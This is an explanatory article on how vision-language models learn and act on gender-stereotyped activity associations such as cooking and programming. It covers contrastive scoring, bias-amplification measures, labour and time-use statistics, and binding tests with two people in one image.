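# Gender-stereotyped activity associations in the decisions of vision-language models

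## What it means for a model to link an activity with a gender

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI models that process both images and text. People use them to caption photographs, search image collections and answer questions about pictures. During training, these models learn which things tend to occur together, including genders and activities. Many models connect cooking with women and programming with men. A gender-activity association is a learned link that makes an activity raise the model's score for one gender. An activity's expected gender is the one the stereotype assigns to it, and its unexpected gender is the other.

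Suppose a photograph shows a man at a stove and a woman at a computer in the same room. A user could ask a model several questions about it, and an association between activity and gender could affect each answer differently.

- Who is cooking? The picture settles this. If the model names the woman, the association may have outweighed what is visible.
- Is the person at the computer a man or a woman? This is easy in good light. If the person wears a hood and faces away from the camera, the model has little to go on except the activity and the surroundings.
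- Which of the two would make the better programmer? Nothing in the photograph bears on this, so any steady preference has to come from somewhere else.
- Can you draw someone cooking in a kitchen? This request goes to a text-to-image generator, a model that turns a written prompt into a picture, and the generator has to give the cook some appearance.

Four kinds of decision matter here: who is doing the activity, what gender an unclear figure is, who suits a job or task, and whom to draw.

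### How the two types of VLM reach an answer

A contrastive encoder turns an image and a text into vectors, called embeddings, and scores how well they match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known contrastive encoder, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the model computes the similarity of all N × N combinations of image and text. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batch size was 32,768, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 others.

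The similarity in question is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. To choose among several captions, CLIP computes the similarity s of each one to the image, divides by a number τ called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

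p(caption k) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

A low temperature can turn a small difference in similarity into a large difference in probability. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 to "a man cooking" and 0.26 to "a woman cooking". At 0.01, the lowest temperature that Radford and colleagues allowed, the probabilities are about 27% for the man and 73% for the woman. A slight bias in the embeddings can therefore decide the answer when the image itself favours neither caption.

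Cosine similarity can also measure the association directly. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor and Dandekar (2025) compared short phrases describing occupations and activities with photographs of faces. A phrase's score is its mean similarity to the men's faces minus its mean similarity to the women's faces, so a positive score means the phrase is closer to the men's faces.

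A generative VLM, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, takes an image and a prompt and writes an answer. It first cuts the image into small square patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) calls the resulting sequence visual tokens, by analogy with the word fragments, or tokens, that a language model processes. For example, the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches. A small network called the merger then compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). That leaves 784 tokens, the figure that *VTCBench* (2025) gives for an image of this size.

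The language model receives those tokens along with the words of the question. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. For a gender question, a researcher can look at the probabilities for the word that indicates gender, without generating the full answer. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) did this with image-captioning models in *VISOGENDER*. They supplied a picture of a doctor and the beginning of a caption, "An image of a doctor and", and checked whether "his" or "her" was more likely to come next.

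The two types overlap. The first LLaVA model used CLIP's vision encoder. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, describes a single trainable matrix that converts CLIP's image features into tokens for the language model. Any gender information in those features can pass through the matrix, and the language model adds associations it learned from text.

### Where models make such decisions

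Image description is the most familiar case. According to Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*, the Gemini model in the TalkBack screen reader describes pictures for blind and low-vision people and answers follow-up questions about them. A user who cannot see the photograph cannot easily notice that the model has named the wrong person as the cook. Companies decide whether descriptions should mention gender at all. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) examined how Facebook decided whether its automatic descriptions should mention gender, race and age.

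In image search, a contrastive encoder ranks pictures by their similarity to the query, so a gender association can change who appears on the first page of results. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) points out that developers also reuse VLM embeddings in content ranking and automated screening. In these uses, the model writes no text that someone could check for bias.

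Software agents that choose on a user's behalf sometimes have to judge people. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) had nine leading VLMs choose between two images in tasks that included shopping and screening job candidates, and found that plausible edits to things like lighting and background shifted the choices considerably. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) used a simpler test of fit, in which five VLMs picked the occupation that best matched a person's photograph from a list that included engineer and homemaker. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested image generation with 30 prompts, including "chef" and "a person cooking in the kitchen". These two prompts are different activity framings, or ways of describing much the same activity, and they may produce images of different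 people.

### Association, stereotype and biased decision

An association is a fact about the model, while a stereotype is a belief that people hold, though writing on bias often treats them as the same thing. Earlier research had found text models that tie homemakers to women and programmers to men, and an image model that wrongly added labels such as "keyboard" to photographs of men and "spoon" to photographs of women. Researchers had relied on their own judgement in calling the image model's errors stereotypes. To test how well associations match stereotypes, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically linked with men or with women.

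More than half of the respondents agreed on a stereotype for only 13 of the objects. Of the 23 people asked about an oven, 12 linked it with women and none with men. For the refrigerator, only 2 of 23 chose women. Nobody linked a keyboard or a laptop with either gender. So a model that detects keyboards where there are men has learned a perhaps harmful association, but these respondents would not have recognised it as a stereotype. The survey asked about objects, though, and respondents could well have answered differently about programming as an activity. Some of those who linked the oven with women explained their choice by the activity, saying that women are expected to stay in the kitchen and cook.

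A decision is biased if it changes with gender when it should not. The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger association produces a more biased decision, and a model can hold an association without stating it or acting on it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, measured associations and decisions in eight text models, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. When forced to spread 100 points over possible levels of status, Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high status for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with profiles identical except for the name. In Gemini and four other models, the surname moved the score by about 0.03 standard deviations or less, and the remaining three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Across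 the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models. Four of the eight also declined every time to infer status from a surname when the prompt let them decline.

The results for contrastive encoders are quite different. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared association scores with what the same models retrieved in searches, using race and gender groups and pleasant or unpleasant words. It found an average correlation of 0.83. Earlier results for word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors, fall in between. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. A re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of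 Static Word Embeddings* (2024), matched the words used in both measurements and found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech.

It plausibly matters how closely the decision is related to the association score. A search engine built on CLIP ranks images by cosine similarity, which is also what the association score is computed from. Abdullah X's models had four kinds of relevant evidence about each applicant and could ignore the name. A photograph of two strangers provides far less evidence, so the reassuring result may not carry over to it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) notes that in human psychology, implicit associations predict behaviour best when people compare two candidates side by side, which is also how many tests of VLMs work.

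A model can associate an activity with one gender internally and answer with the other. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that VLMs answered "male" for some images of florists whose gender was obscured, even though the models represented those images internally as closer to women.

### Three standards for an unbiased answer

To call an answer biased, one needs some idea of the unbiased one, and researchers use three.

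*What the image shows* is the right standard when the picture contains the answer, as it does for "who is cooking?". Hall and colleagues apply it by measuring an accuracy gap, the share of men whose pronoun the model gets right minus the same share for women. If the picture hides the person's gender, the correct answer under this standard is that one cannot tell.

*Equal rates* are a suitable standard for decisions in which gender ought to make no difference, such as choosing between equally qualified applicants. Researchers measure the selection gap, which is the difference between the rates at which a model selects, or says yes to, men and women. They usually compute it on matched images, which differ in the person's perceived gender and as little else as possible. The standard rests on a value judgement, and Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*,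 argue that researchers apply it too widely. A model that ignores all differences between groups could pass 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed. Their examples of the consequences include Google's Gemini drawing racially diverse Nazis, and Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

*Real-world shares* fit cases where the output is supposed to describe the world as it is, but it is hard to choose which share to use. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares generated pictures with US labour statistics, in which the category it uses for "scientist" is 48% women. Physicists are about 20% women and psychologists about 75%, so a set of pictures with one woman in five is about right if the prompt was taken to mean physicists, but badly skewed if it was taken to mean psychologists or scientists in general. The problem is worse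 for activities, because labour statistics count paid chefs and cannot supply the share of women among people making dinner at home.

In the US figures that Marin-Llobet and colleagues use, 26.4% of chefs are women. If an image generator returns seven men and three women for "chef", it comes close to the real-world share but fails the standard of equal rates, with a selection gap of 40 percentage points. If it returns five men and five women, it meets the standard of equal rates but is further from the real-world share. The remaining standard does not apply because there is no input picture.

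The wording of the question also affects whether a model appears to link an activity with a gender, as a test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues shows. They gave four openly available VLMs, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 60 pictures of chefs whose gender was not visible. When asked to "Describe what this person is doing", the models always gave gender-neutral answers, which is all the images support. The researchers then used a forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of two answers with no option to decline. All four models answered "male" for all 60 pictures. This result matches neither equal rates nor real-world shares, since about a quarter of chefs are women. But it doesn't show that the models treat female chefs as impossible, because a model that put the chance of a man at 74% and always gave the likelier answer would also answer "male" every time.

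The same model can also look biased against men by one standard and against women by another. CLIP was less accurate for men on Hall and colleagues' photographs of a single person at work, identifying the correct pronoun more often for women by 14 percentage points. But it fell short of equal retrieval for women when the researchers searched with a neutral caption such as "the doctor and their patient". It tended to rank men higher, although half of the candidate pictures showed women in the job.

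### Perceived gender

None of these measurements records how the people in the pictures identify. Hall and colleagues collected their 690 images from the web and had no contact with the people in them, so they labelled each person's gender from facial features, hair and clothing. These labels record perceived gender, which may differ from the person's gender identity. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), every model tested matched the human annotators' gender labels on more than 94% of images. Errors on harder questions are therefore unlikely to come from misidentifying perceived gender.

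Nearly all the studies use two gender categories, mostly for practical reasons. The image collections and labour statistics record only two, and a score defined as men minus women cannot include a third group. The Chicago Face Database, the set of portraits that Ghate and colleagues used, also sorts participants into women and men, even though it relies on how they identified themselves. Marin-Llobet and colleagues built their measure on one list of words like "man" and "father" and another of words like "woman" and "mother". They think it could include further categories but have not tested that.

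The findings leave out non-binary people and can misdescribe transgender people whose gender annotators labelled wrongly. Hall and colleagues expect models to do worse on both groups, which are scarce in the image collections. They also warn that a model must be good at reading gender from appearance to score well on their test, and that this ability could be misused in surveillance.

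## How cooking and programming acquire a gender in training

A model learns to associate an activity with a gender from pictures and text that people made, so the explanation starts with who actually cooks and who programs. In the United States, men do most of the paid work in both. In labour figures from a few years ago, women made up 19.5% of computer programmers and 22.8% of chefs and head cooks. Marin-Llobet and colleagues use a slightly higher figure for chefs, 26.4%. The share of women varies a lot across other food jobs. Women made up 62.5% of bakers but only 22.1% of butchers and other meat, poultry and fish workers, according to the 2025 averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*.

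Unpaid cooking leans the other way. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers asked about 6,100 people what they had done the day before. On an average day in 2025, 87% of women and 75% of men did some household activity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* breaks this down, with hours averaged over everyone, including people who did none:

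| Activity on an average day | Men who did it | Women who did it | Men's hours | Women's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drink preparation | 55.2% | 68.1% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Kitchen and food cleanup | 16.1% | 33.5% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Housework, such as cleaning and laundry | 23.8% | 47.9% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Computer use for leisure, except games | 14.5% | 14.9% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

If there were equal numbers of men and women, women would be about 55% of the people who prepare food on a given day and would account for about 62% of the time spent on it. So if photographs of people cooking were taken at random moments in American kitchens, about 62% would show a woman. The survey has no category for programming as a hobby, but men and women hardly differ in the closest category, leisure computer use.

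The survey records only a person's main activity at each moment, and it has no data for six weeks of autumn 2025, when the federal government shut down. The long-run change is much too large for that gap to explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *46 percent of men did food preparation or cleanup on average day* (2018) reports that the share of men doing these tasks rose from 35% in 2003 to 46% in 2017. By 2025 it was 57.9%. Some widely used image collections consist of photographs uploaded before 2015, so a model trained on them learns from an older division of labour.

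### Programmer and homemaker in word vectors

Researchers first studied these associations closely in text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a popular word embedding that covers 3 million English words and phrases. Each has a vector of 300 numbers, which an algorithm called word2vec learned from Google News articles. The algorithm uses only information about which words occur together, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The difference between two vectors can then capture a relationship:

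man − woman ≈ king − queen

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

Solving "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" by this arithmetic gives "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues also placed occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". The most extreme occupations were homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege at the "he" end. Computer programmer is not among the twelve most extreme "he" occupations, so the analogy in the paper's title is probably not the embedding's strongest stereotype.

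Counting how often words appear together can give the wrong gender association. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, so a simple count would associate nursing with men. The embedding still places "nurse" closer to "female" because it reflects the many other contexts in which the word occurs.

Associations can also spread between words that don't mention gender. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of its link with "softball" to gender. Deleting "man" and "woman" from the training text would probably leave some of these associations in place.

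### What the 33% and 68% for cooking measure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, asked whether a model trained on pictures with a gender skew copies the skew or makes it worse. They used imSitu, a dataset of photographs labeled with the activity shown and the people and things involved in it. A cooking picture might have "woman" as the agent (the person doing the activity) and "spatula" as the tool. After removing activities that people rarely perform, they had 212 activities and about 60,000 images.

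Their measure of the skew is a share. For an activity o and a gender g, with c(o, g) standing for the number of images that combine them, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

In the training set, the agent was a woman in about 66% of cooking images and a man in 33%. The trained model then labelled pictures it had not seen, and among those it labelled as cooking, 84% had a woman as the agent and 16% a man. Bias amplification is the increase in the bias score from the training data to the predictions:

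0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18

The abstract reports the same result as the gap between women's and men's shares, in percentage points. It describes cooking as "over 33% more likely to involve females than males" in the training set (66 − 33 = 33) and puts the disparity at 68% for the trained model (84 − 16 = 68). In ordinary usage, "33% more likely" would mean four women for every three men, but the training set had two women for every man, and the predictions had more than five. The 33% gap is also easy to confuse with the men's share, which is also 33%.

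The model could do this because it predicted the activity and its agent together. It gave each combination, such as "cooking with a woman as agent", a score with one part that depended on the image and another that was the same for every image. The fixed part can grow simply because the combination is common in training. Zhao and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only for accuracy tends towards the majority answer, since errors on the minority barely lower its accuracy. Suppose two-thirds of the cooks in 100 pictures are women, and a model identifies the cook's gender in 47 pictures and labels the cook "woman" in the other 53. It would then label about 84 of the 100 cooks "woman". Nobody measured how often the real model failed to identify the cook's gender, but this example shows that heavy amplification doesn't require a strong stereotype in every picture.

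Cooking is an extreme case. Average amplification across all activities was 0.050, and 45.75% of activities showed any. The average was higher, at 0.072, for activities where one gender already had at least 70% of the training images. Men made up 40% of the people serving in the training images but 12% in the model's predictions, and the model predicted that every person tuning something was a man. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for objects in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where knives, forks and spoons shifted further towards women, and keyboards and computer mice further towards men.

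They also tried a correction that adjusts all test predictions together until each activity's gender ratio is close to the one in training. On the test images, average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%.

### Two directions of error

An inflated share of women among predicted cooks could come from two mistakes. The model might take a man at the stove for a woman, or it might report that a woman is cooking when she is doing something else. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that the 2017 measure merges the two, because it looks only at what the model predicted and never checks the true labels. They proposed measuring them separately:

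- Activity-to-gender amplification: P(predicted woman | activity) − P(woman | activity)
- Gender-to-activity amplification: P(predicted activity | woman) − P(activity | woman)

The sign flips for pairs that are negatively linked in the data, such as men and cooking, so a positive value always means the model has strengthened an existing link.

In their example, a dataset has 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting. If a model labels 36 of the 40 women as painting, it is wrong about what at least six of them are doing, and gender-to-activity amplification for women is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. If it instead labels 36 of the 40 painters as women, it has mislabeled at least six men, and activity-to-gender amplification is also 0.15. The two errors also need different remedies, since the caption "a person painting" avoids the second but not the first.

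Wang and Russakovsky then re-examined the MS-COCO predictions from 2017. In pictures that contained a keyboard, the model predicted a man 78% of the time, although the true share was 70%. But in pictures of men, it detected keyboards less often than it should have. The error therefore came from the model's guesses about gender, not from over-detecting keyboards in pictures of men.

They also found that the 2017 measure's baseline didn't account for MS-COCO having about 2.5 times as many pictures of men as of women. Men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, so the measure treated ovens as linked with men. But men are about 71% of the dataset, so they appear with ovens less often than expected. When the model's predictions lowered men's share of the oven pictures by 10 percentage points, the measure recorded a reduction in bias, even though the shift was towards the stereotype.

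Wang and Russakovsky's most damaging result for the original finding is that most of the average amplification for objects came from the model's general tendency to answer "man". The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they changed the cut-off for answering "man" so that the overall rates matched, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction by Zhao and colleagues had only reduced it to 0.021. This tendency can't explain the cooking result, where the model erred towards women. But the reanalysis did not cover imSitu, so it is still unclear how much of the rise from 66% to 84% came from each direction of error.

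Another of their experiments shows that activity-to-gender amplification is likely to be worst when the people in an image are hidden and the model has only the rest of the scene to go on. They trained models on MS-COCO images with the people visible, covered with noise, or fully masked. Activity-to-gender amplification was 0.027 with the people visible, 0.043 with noise and 0.049 with full masking, though the difference between the last two was within the variation across training runs. Gender-to-activity amplification dropped slightly below zero as the people were hidden.

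Amplification is always measured relative to a baseline, and a perfectly accurate model scores zero however skewed its data are. Wang and Russakovsky illustrated the effect of the baseline with a text model that fills in missing pronouns and occupations. Its amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 compared with equal use of "he" and "she", but −0.125 when the same answers were compared with US labour statistics. In later simulations for *DPA* (2024), the directional measure stayed at zero whenever the training data were balanced, no matter how biased the model's predictions were. A team that balances its cooking pictures and then relies on this measure could miss a bias that came from elsewhere. Amplification is also harder to measure in captions, because they are free text with no fixed set of labels. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) proposes a directional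 measure for captions and notes that scores from an earlier caption measure can change with the model used to encode the sentences.

### How people label men and women

The skew described so far comes from which pictures exist, but people also describe similar pictures differently depending on who is in them. *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) studies this using ManyNames, a dataset in which about 31 English speakers named the same person or object in a photograph. For pictures of people playing sport, it compares names based on the activity, such as "surfer" or "tennis player", with names for the person, such as "woman" or "boy".

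On average, 46% of the names people gave men and boys mentioned the sport, compared with 35% for women and girls. When naming one woman with a surfboard, 16 people chose "woman" and 14 chose "surfer". For a man in a similar picture, 24 people chose "surfer" and 6 chose "man".

There were also fewer pictures of women (527) than of men (1,219). Women made up about 30% of the people pictured, although recent figures put them at around 45% of people who play sport in England and of college athletes in the United States. If each picture had one caption that used a single name drawn from these answers, men would account for 70% of the pictures but about 75% of the captions that name the sport. In a model's image-text training data, the word "surfer" would then appear with men more often than the pictures alone would suggest.

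Harrison and colleagues also tested a model trained to reproduce people's choice of names. It gave sport names a weight of 48.5% for men and 36.6% for women, similar to the human answers. They found no evidence of amplification, though they had only 89 test images. Their analysis of the human answers accounted only for gender, so part of the difference could come from what else the photographs show, for example if more of the men were competing. The study also does not cover cooking, where the pattern might be reversed, with a woman at a stove more readily called a cook than a man.

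### From captions to CLIP's vectors

CLIP learns by matching images with their captions. If captions about cooking come mostly with pictures of women, the vector for "cooking" moves towards the features those pictures share. These include pans and stoves, but can also include the women's appearance, because the training objective doesn't separate features of the activity from features of the person doing it.

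Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested how much of the result the data explain. LAION-400M is a public collection of image-text pairs from the web that had no labels for the people in it, so they used automatic tools to draw more than 276 million boxes around people and label their perceived gender and race. A linear fit based only on how often things occur together in this data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. This is the best evidence at this scale that the skew passes from data to model, but it is a correlation, because nobody retrained the models on different data. The remaining 30–40% of the bias comes from less direct patterns or from the training itself.

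Konavoor and Dandekar looked for the association in the vectors produced by four trained CLIP-style encoders. They took 220 face photographs, split evenly between perceived men and women, and cropped them closely around the face. They compared the faces with 150 short statements in six categories: emotional, cognitive, domestic, technical, professional and physical labour. (A table in the paper lists 320 statements.) They put each statement into several neutral templates, such as "A person performing" followed by the activity, and averaged the resulting vectors.

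The association score is an activity's average similarity to the men's vectors minus its average similarity to the women's. It is easy to work out by hand with vectors of two numbers instead of hundreds. In this example, the vector for "cooking" is (0.6, 0.8). All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Face | Vector | Similarity to "cooking" |
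|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Man 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Woman 1 | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Woman 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |

The men average 0.78 and the women 0.90, so the score is 0.78 − 0.90 = −0.12, which leans towards women.

With four faces this could easily be luck, so Konavoor and Dandekar checked for that in two ways. One was bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from each group of faces, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time. Drawing Man 2 twice and Woman 1 twice would give 0.96 − 0.80 = +0.16, so in this example even the direction is uncertain. They drew 1,000 such samples for each statement and took the range that held the middle 95% of the scores. For whole categories, they resampled the statements instead of the faces.

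The label-swap test pools all the faces, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the score. The four faces can form two pairs in three ways, which give scores of 0.12, 0.28 and 0.08, ignoring sign. The average is 0.16, so the real division into men and women produces a smaller difference than a typical random one. In the actual study, the average score for the real division, again ignoring sign, was between 1.84 and 2.00 times the random level in all four encoders. This suggests that gender affects how these encoders match faces with statements.

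The results by category are much harder to accept:

| Category | Score (positive = closer to men's faces) | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic labour | +1.180 | 0.097 to 0.080 |
| Professional roles | +0.835 | −0.284 to 0.110 |
| Physical labour | +0.297 | 0.034 to 0.208 |
| Emotional labour | −0.178 | −0.674 to −0.104 |
| Cognitive labour | −0.410 | −0.184 to −0.008 |
| Technical labour | −0.898 | −0.012 to 0.080 |

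In the category table, domestic labour leans towards men and technical labour towards women, the opposite of the stereotype. But five of the six intervals do not contain their own scores, and the interval for domestic labour has its ends in the wrong order. Cosine similarity also runs only from −1 to 1, so a difference of 1.18 would need something like +0.59 for men's faces and −0.59 for women's. Two sets of cropped portraits are very unlikely to differ that much, so the scores are probably on some other scale, which Konavoor and Dandekar do not explain. The individual statements they list look much more like the familiar stereotypes, with engineer, carpenter and mechanic among those closest to men, and nurse, caregiver and receptionist among those closest to women. Given these contradictions, the category table is poor evidence either for a stereotype about domestic and technical work or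 for its reverse.

A gender difference that has nothing to do with any activity can also affect the score. If an encoder placed every sentence slightly closer to women's faces than to men's, cooking and programming would both get negative scores, and the label-swap test would still detect a difference between the genders. Subtracting the score of a neutral phrase such as "a person" would help, as would comparing cooking directly with programming.

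Even a sound score only partly predicts the model's decisions. In image search, the spread of similarities within each gender matters as much as the difference between the averages. Suppose "cooking" has a score of −0.02 and the similarities are normally distributed within each gender. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a randomly chosen woman's face ranks above a randomly chosen man's about 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05, this falls to about 61%.

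CLIP guesses the gender of a person in a photograph by comparing the image with two captions, such as "a man cooking" and "a woman cooking". Because both captions contain "cooking", the guess depends on how well "man" and "woman" fit the picture in that context, which the association score does not measure. If the photograph clearly shows a man, the similarities might be 0.30 for the first caption and 0.24 for the second. At a temperature of 0.01, the correct caption then has a probability of more than 99%, and a shift of 0.02 towards women would lower it only to about 98%. The same shift could decide the answer if the person had their back to the camera. A score based on portraits of one person at a time also cannot show which of two people in a kitchen the model will take for the cook.

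## Identifying who is doing the activity when a man and a woman are both present

If a picture shows a man and a woman and only one of them is cooking, a model has to recognise both people and the activity, then connect the activity to the right person. Researchers call this last step binding. *GABInsight* (Abdollahi, Ghaznavi et al., 2024) tested whether gender-activity associations interfere with binding in 12 contrastive encoders, including four versions of CLIP. These models are all fairly old, dating from roughly 2021 to 2023, and none of them answers questions the way a generative VLM does.

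### How GABInsight chose its activities and made its pictures

The activities came from three lists. GPT-4 generated the first list, of more than 100 activities that people stereotypically link with men or women, and the second, of more than 1,000 sentences about hobbies, jobs and everyday life. For the third, Abdollahi and colleagues sampled 20 million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M and extracted verb-object pairs, such as "bake" and "bread", from the captions. They counted how often each verb-object pair had a male or female subject and kept the pairs whose ratio differed significantly from the average.

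They then ran all three lists through RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Given a sentence such as "a ___ is baking bread", RoBERTa assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap, and the bias score is

bias = log [P(man | sentence) / P(woman | sentence)]

If "man" had a probability of 0.30 and "woman" 0.10, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1. Men are the expected gender for activities with positive scores, and women for those with negative scores. Abdollahi and colleagues kept activities from the two extremes, which left 12 stereotypical activities, 15 everyday ones and 10 from LAION.

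The 37 activities do not include cooking in general, and the food activities are split between the genders. Women are the expected gender for baking cake, baking bread and preparing herbal teas, and men for carving the turkey and handling barbecue equipment. Men are also the expected gender for "programming new software". These labels come from a text model's predictions, not a survey of people. At least one, shaving facial hair, has more to do with bodies than with stereotypes.

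Photographs of some combinations of people and activities are scarce, so Abdollahi and colleagues generated about 5,500 images with DALL-E 3. Other image generators had often failed to show the intended activity, particularly in more complex scenes. Each activity has four groups of at least 26 images, which differ in whether the person doing the activity is of the expected gender and whether that person is alone or with someone of the other gender. Human reviewers removed pictures that didn't match the description. A standard measure of image quality was almost the same for the expected and unexpected groups, but it doesn't capture how clearly a picture shows who is doing the activity. Image generators also have gender biases.

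### What happened when a second person appeared

Take a picture of a woman repairing a device while a man stands nearby. The encoder compares it with two captions:

- "a woman is repairing a device and a man is in the scene"
- "a man is repairing a device and a woman is in the scene"

The model's answer is the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the image. Both captions contain the same words, so the model can reliably choose the right one only if it uses the word order and can tell who is holding the tools. The task is much easier with only one person in the picture and captions such as "a woman is repairing a device", because the model can recognise a woman and ignore what she is doing.

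With one person, the models chose the right caption about 80% of the time, whichever gender was acting. When the unexpected gender was acting, adding someone of the expected gender lowered accuracy by 33.2% on average. In pictures with two people, accuracy was 13.2% lower when the unexpected gender was acting than when the expected gender was. These figures only fit the other results if they are percentage points, which gives approximately the following averages:

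| Who is acting | Alone | With someone of the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 80% | 60% |
| Unexpected gender | 80% | 47% |

The two-person figures were calculated from the drops, but they agree with the averages in the paper, which are above 60% and below 50%. A few models declined only slightly when the second person appeared.

These headline figures cover only the 12 stereotypical activities. That group includes physical repairs, poker and applying nail polish, but neither baking nor programming.

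### Separating the stereotype from the failure to bind

Accuracy fell by about 20 points when a second person appeared, even though the expected gender was doing the activity, so much of the 33-point drop is unrelated to stereotypes. The remaining 13 points depended on which gender was doing the activity.

A simple model makes the split clearer. Suppose an encoder identifies the person acting in a share k of the pictures and guesses in the rest, choosing the expected gender with probability q. Its accuracy would be

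expected gender acting: k + (1 − k)q

unexpected gender acting: k + (1 − k)(1 − q)

Setting these equal to 0.60 and 0.47 gives k = 0.07 and q = 0.57. On this reading, the encoders could identify who was doing the activity in only about 7% of the two-person pictures. In the rest, their guesses modestly favored the expected gender. Without any stereotype, they would still have been right only about 53% of the time.

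Abdollahi and colleagues also reversed the task. They gave each model one caption and two pictures, each showing a man and a woman. In one picture the person of the expected gender was doing the activity, and in the other the person of the unexpected gender was doing it. Accuracy was about 50%, which is chance, compared with about 90% when each picture showed only one person. When the caption was neutral, such as "a person is repairing a device", the models chose the picture with the expected gender acting about half the time.

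It may seem odd that the same encoders show a stereotype when choosing captions but not when choosing pictures. Made-up similarities for an encoder that cannot bind at all show how this can happen:

| Picture | Caption: man repairing | Caption: woman repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Man repairing, woman nearby | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Woman repairing, man nearby | 0.32 | 0.31 |

For both pictures, the caption with the man repairing scores higher by 0.01, so when the encoder chooses between captions, it is always right if the man is repairing and always wrong if the woman is. When it chooses between pictures, it picks the second one for both captions, perhaps because that picture shows the device more clearly, and is right half the time. The preference for the man's caption doesn't affect this choice because it adds the same amount to both pictures' scores. A result of 50% when choosing between pictures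 is therefore good evidence of a failure to bind, but it can't rule out a stereotype.

### Is the bias mainly in the text encoder?

Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that most of the bias is in the text encoder. Their most direct evidence is a test without pictures, in which they compared the embedding of a sentence such as "a person is repairing a device" with the embeddings of the same sentence about a man and about a woman, and recorded which was closer. The paper reports the share of activities for which the expected gender was closer, and the table below converts those shares into counts.

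| Text encoder | LAION activities (of 10) | Everyday (of 15) | Stereotypical (of 12) | Total (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 9 | 15 | 12 | 36 |
| CoCa ViT-L-14 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 35 |
| CoCa ViT-B-32 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 34 |
| EVA01 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 31 |
| EVA02 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 31 |
| AltCLIP | 8 | 11 | 11 | 30 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 27 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 26 |
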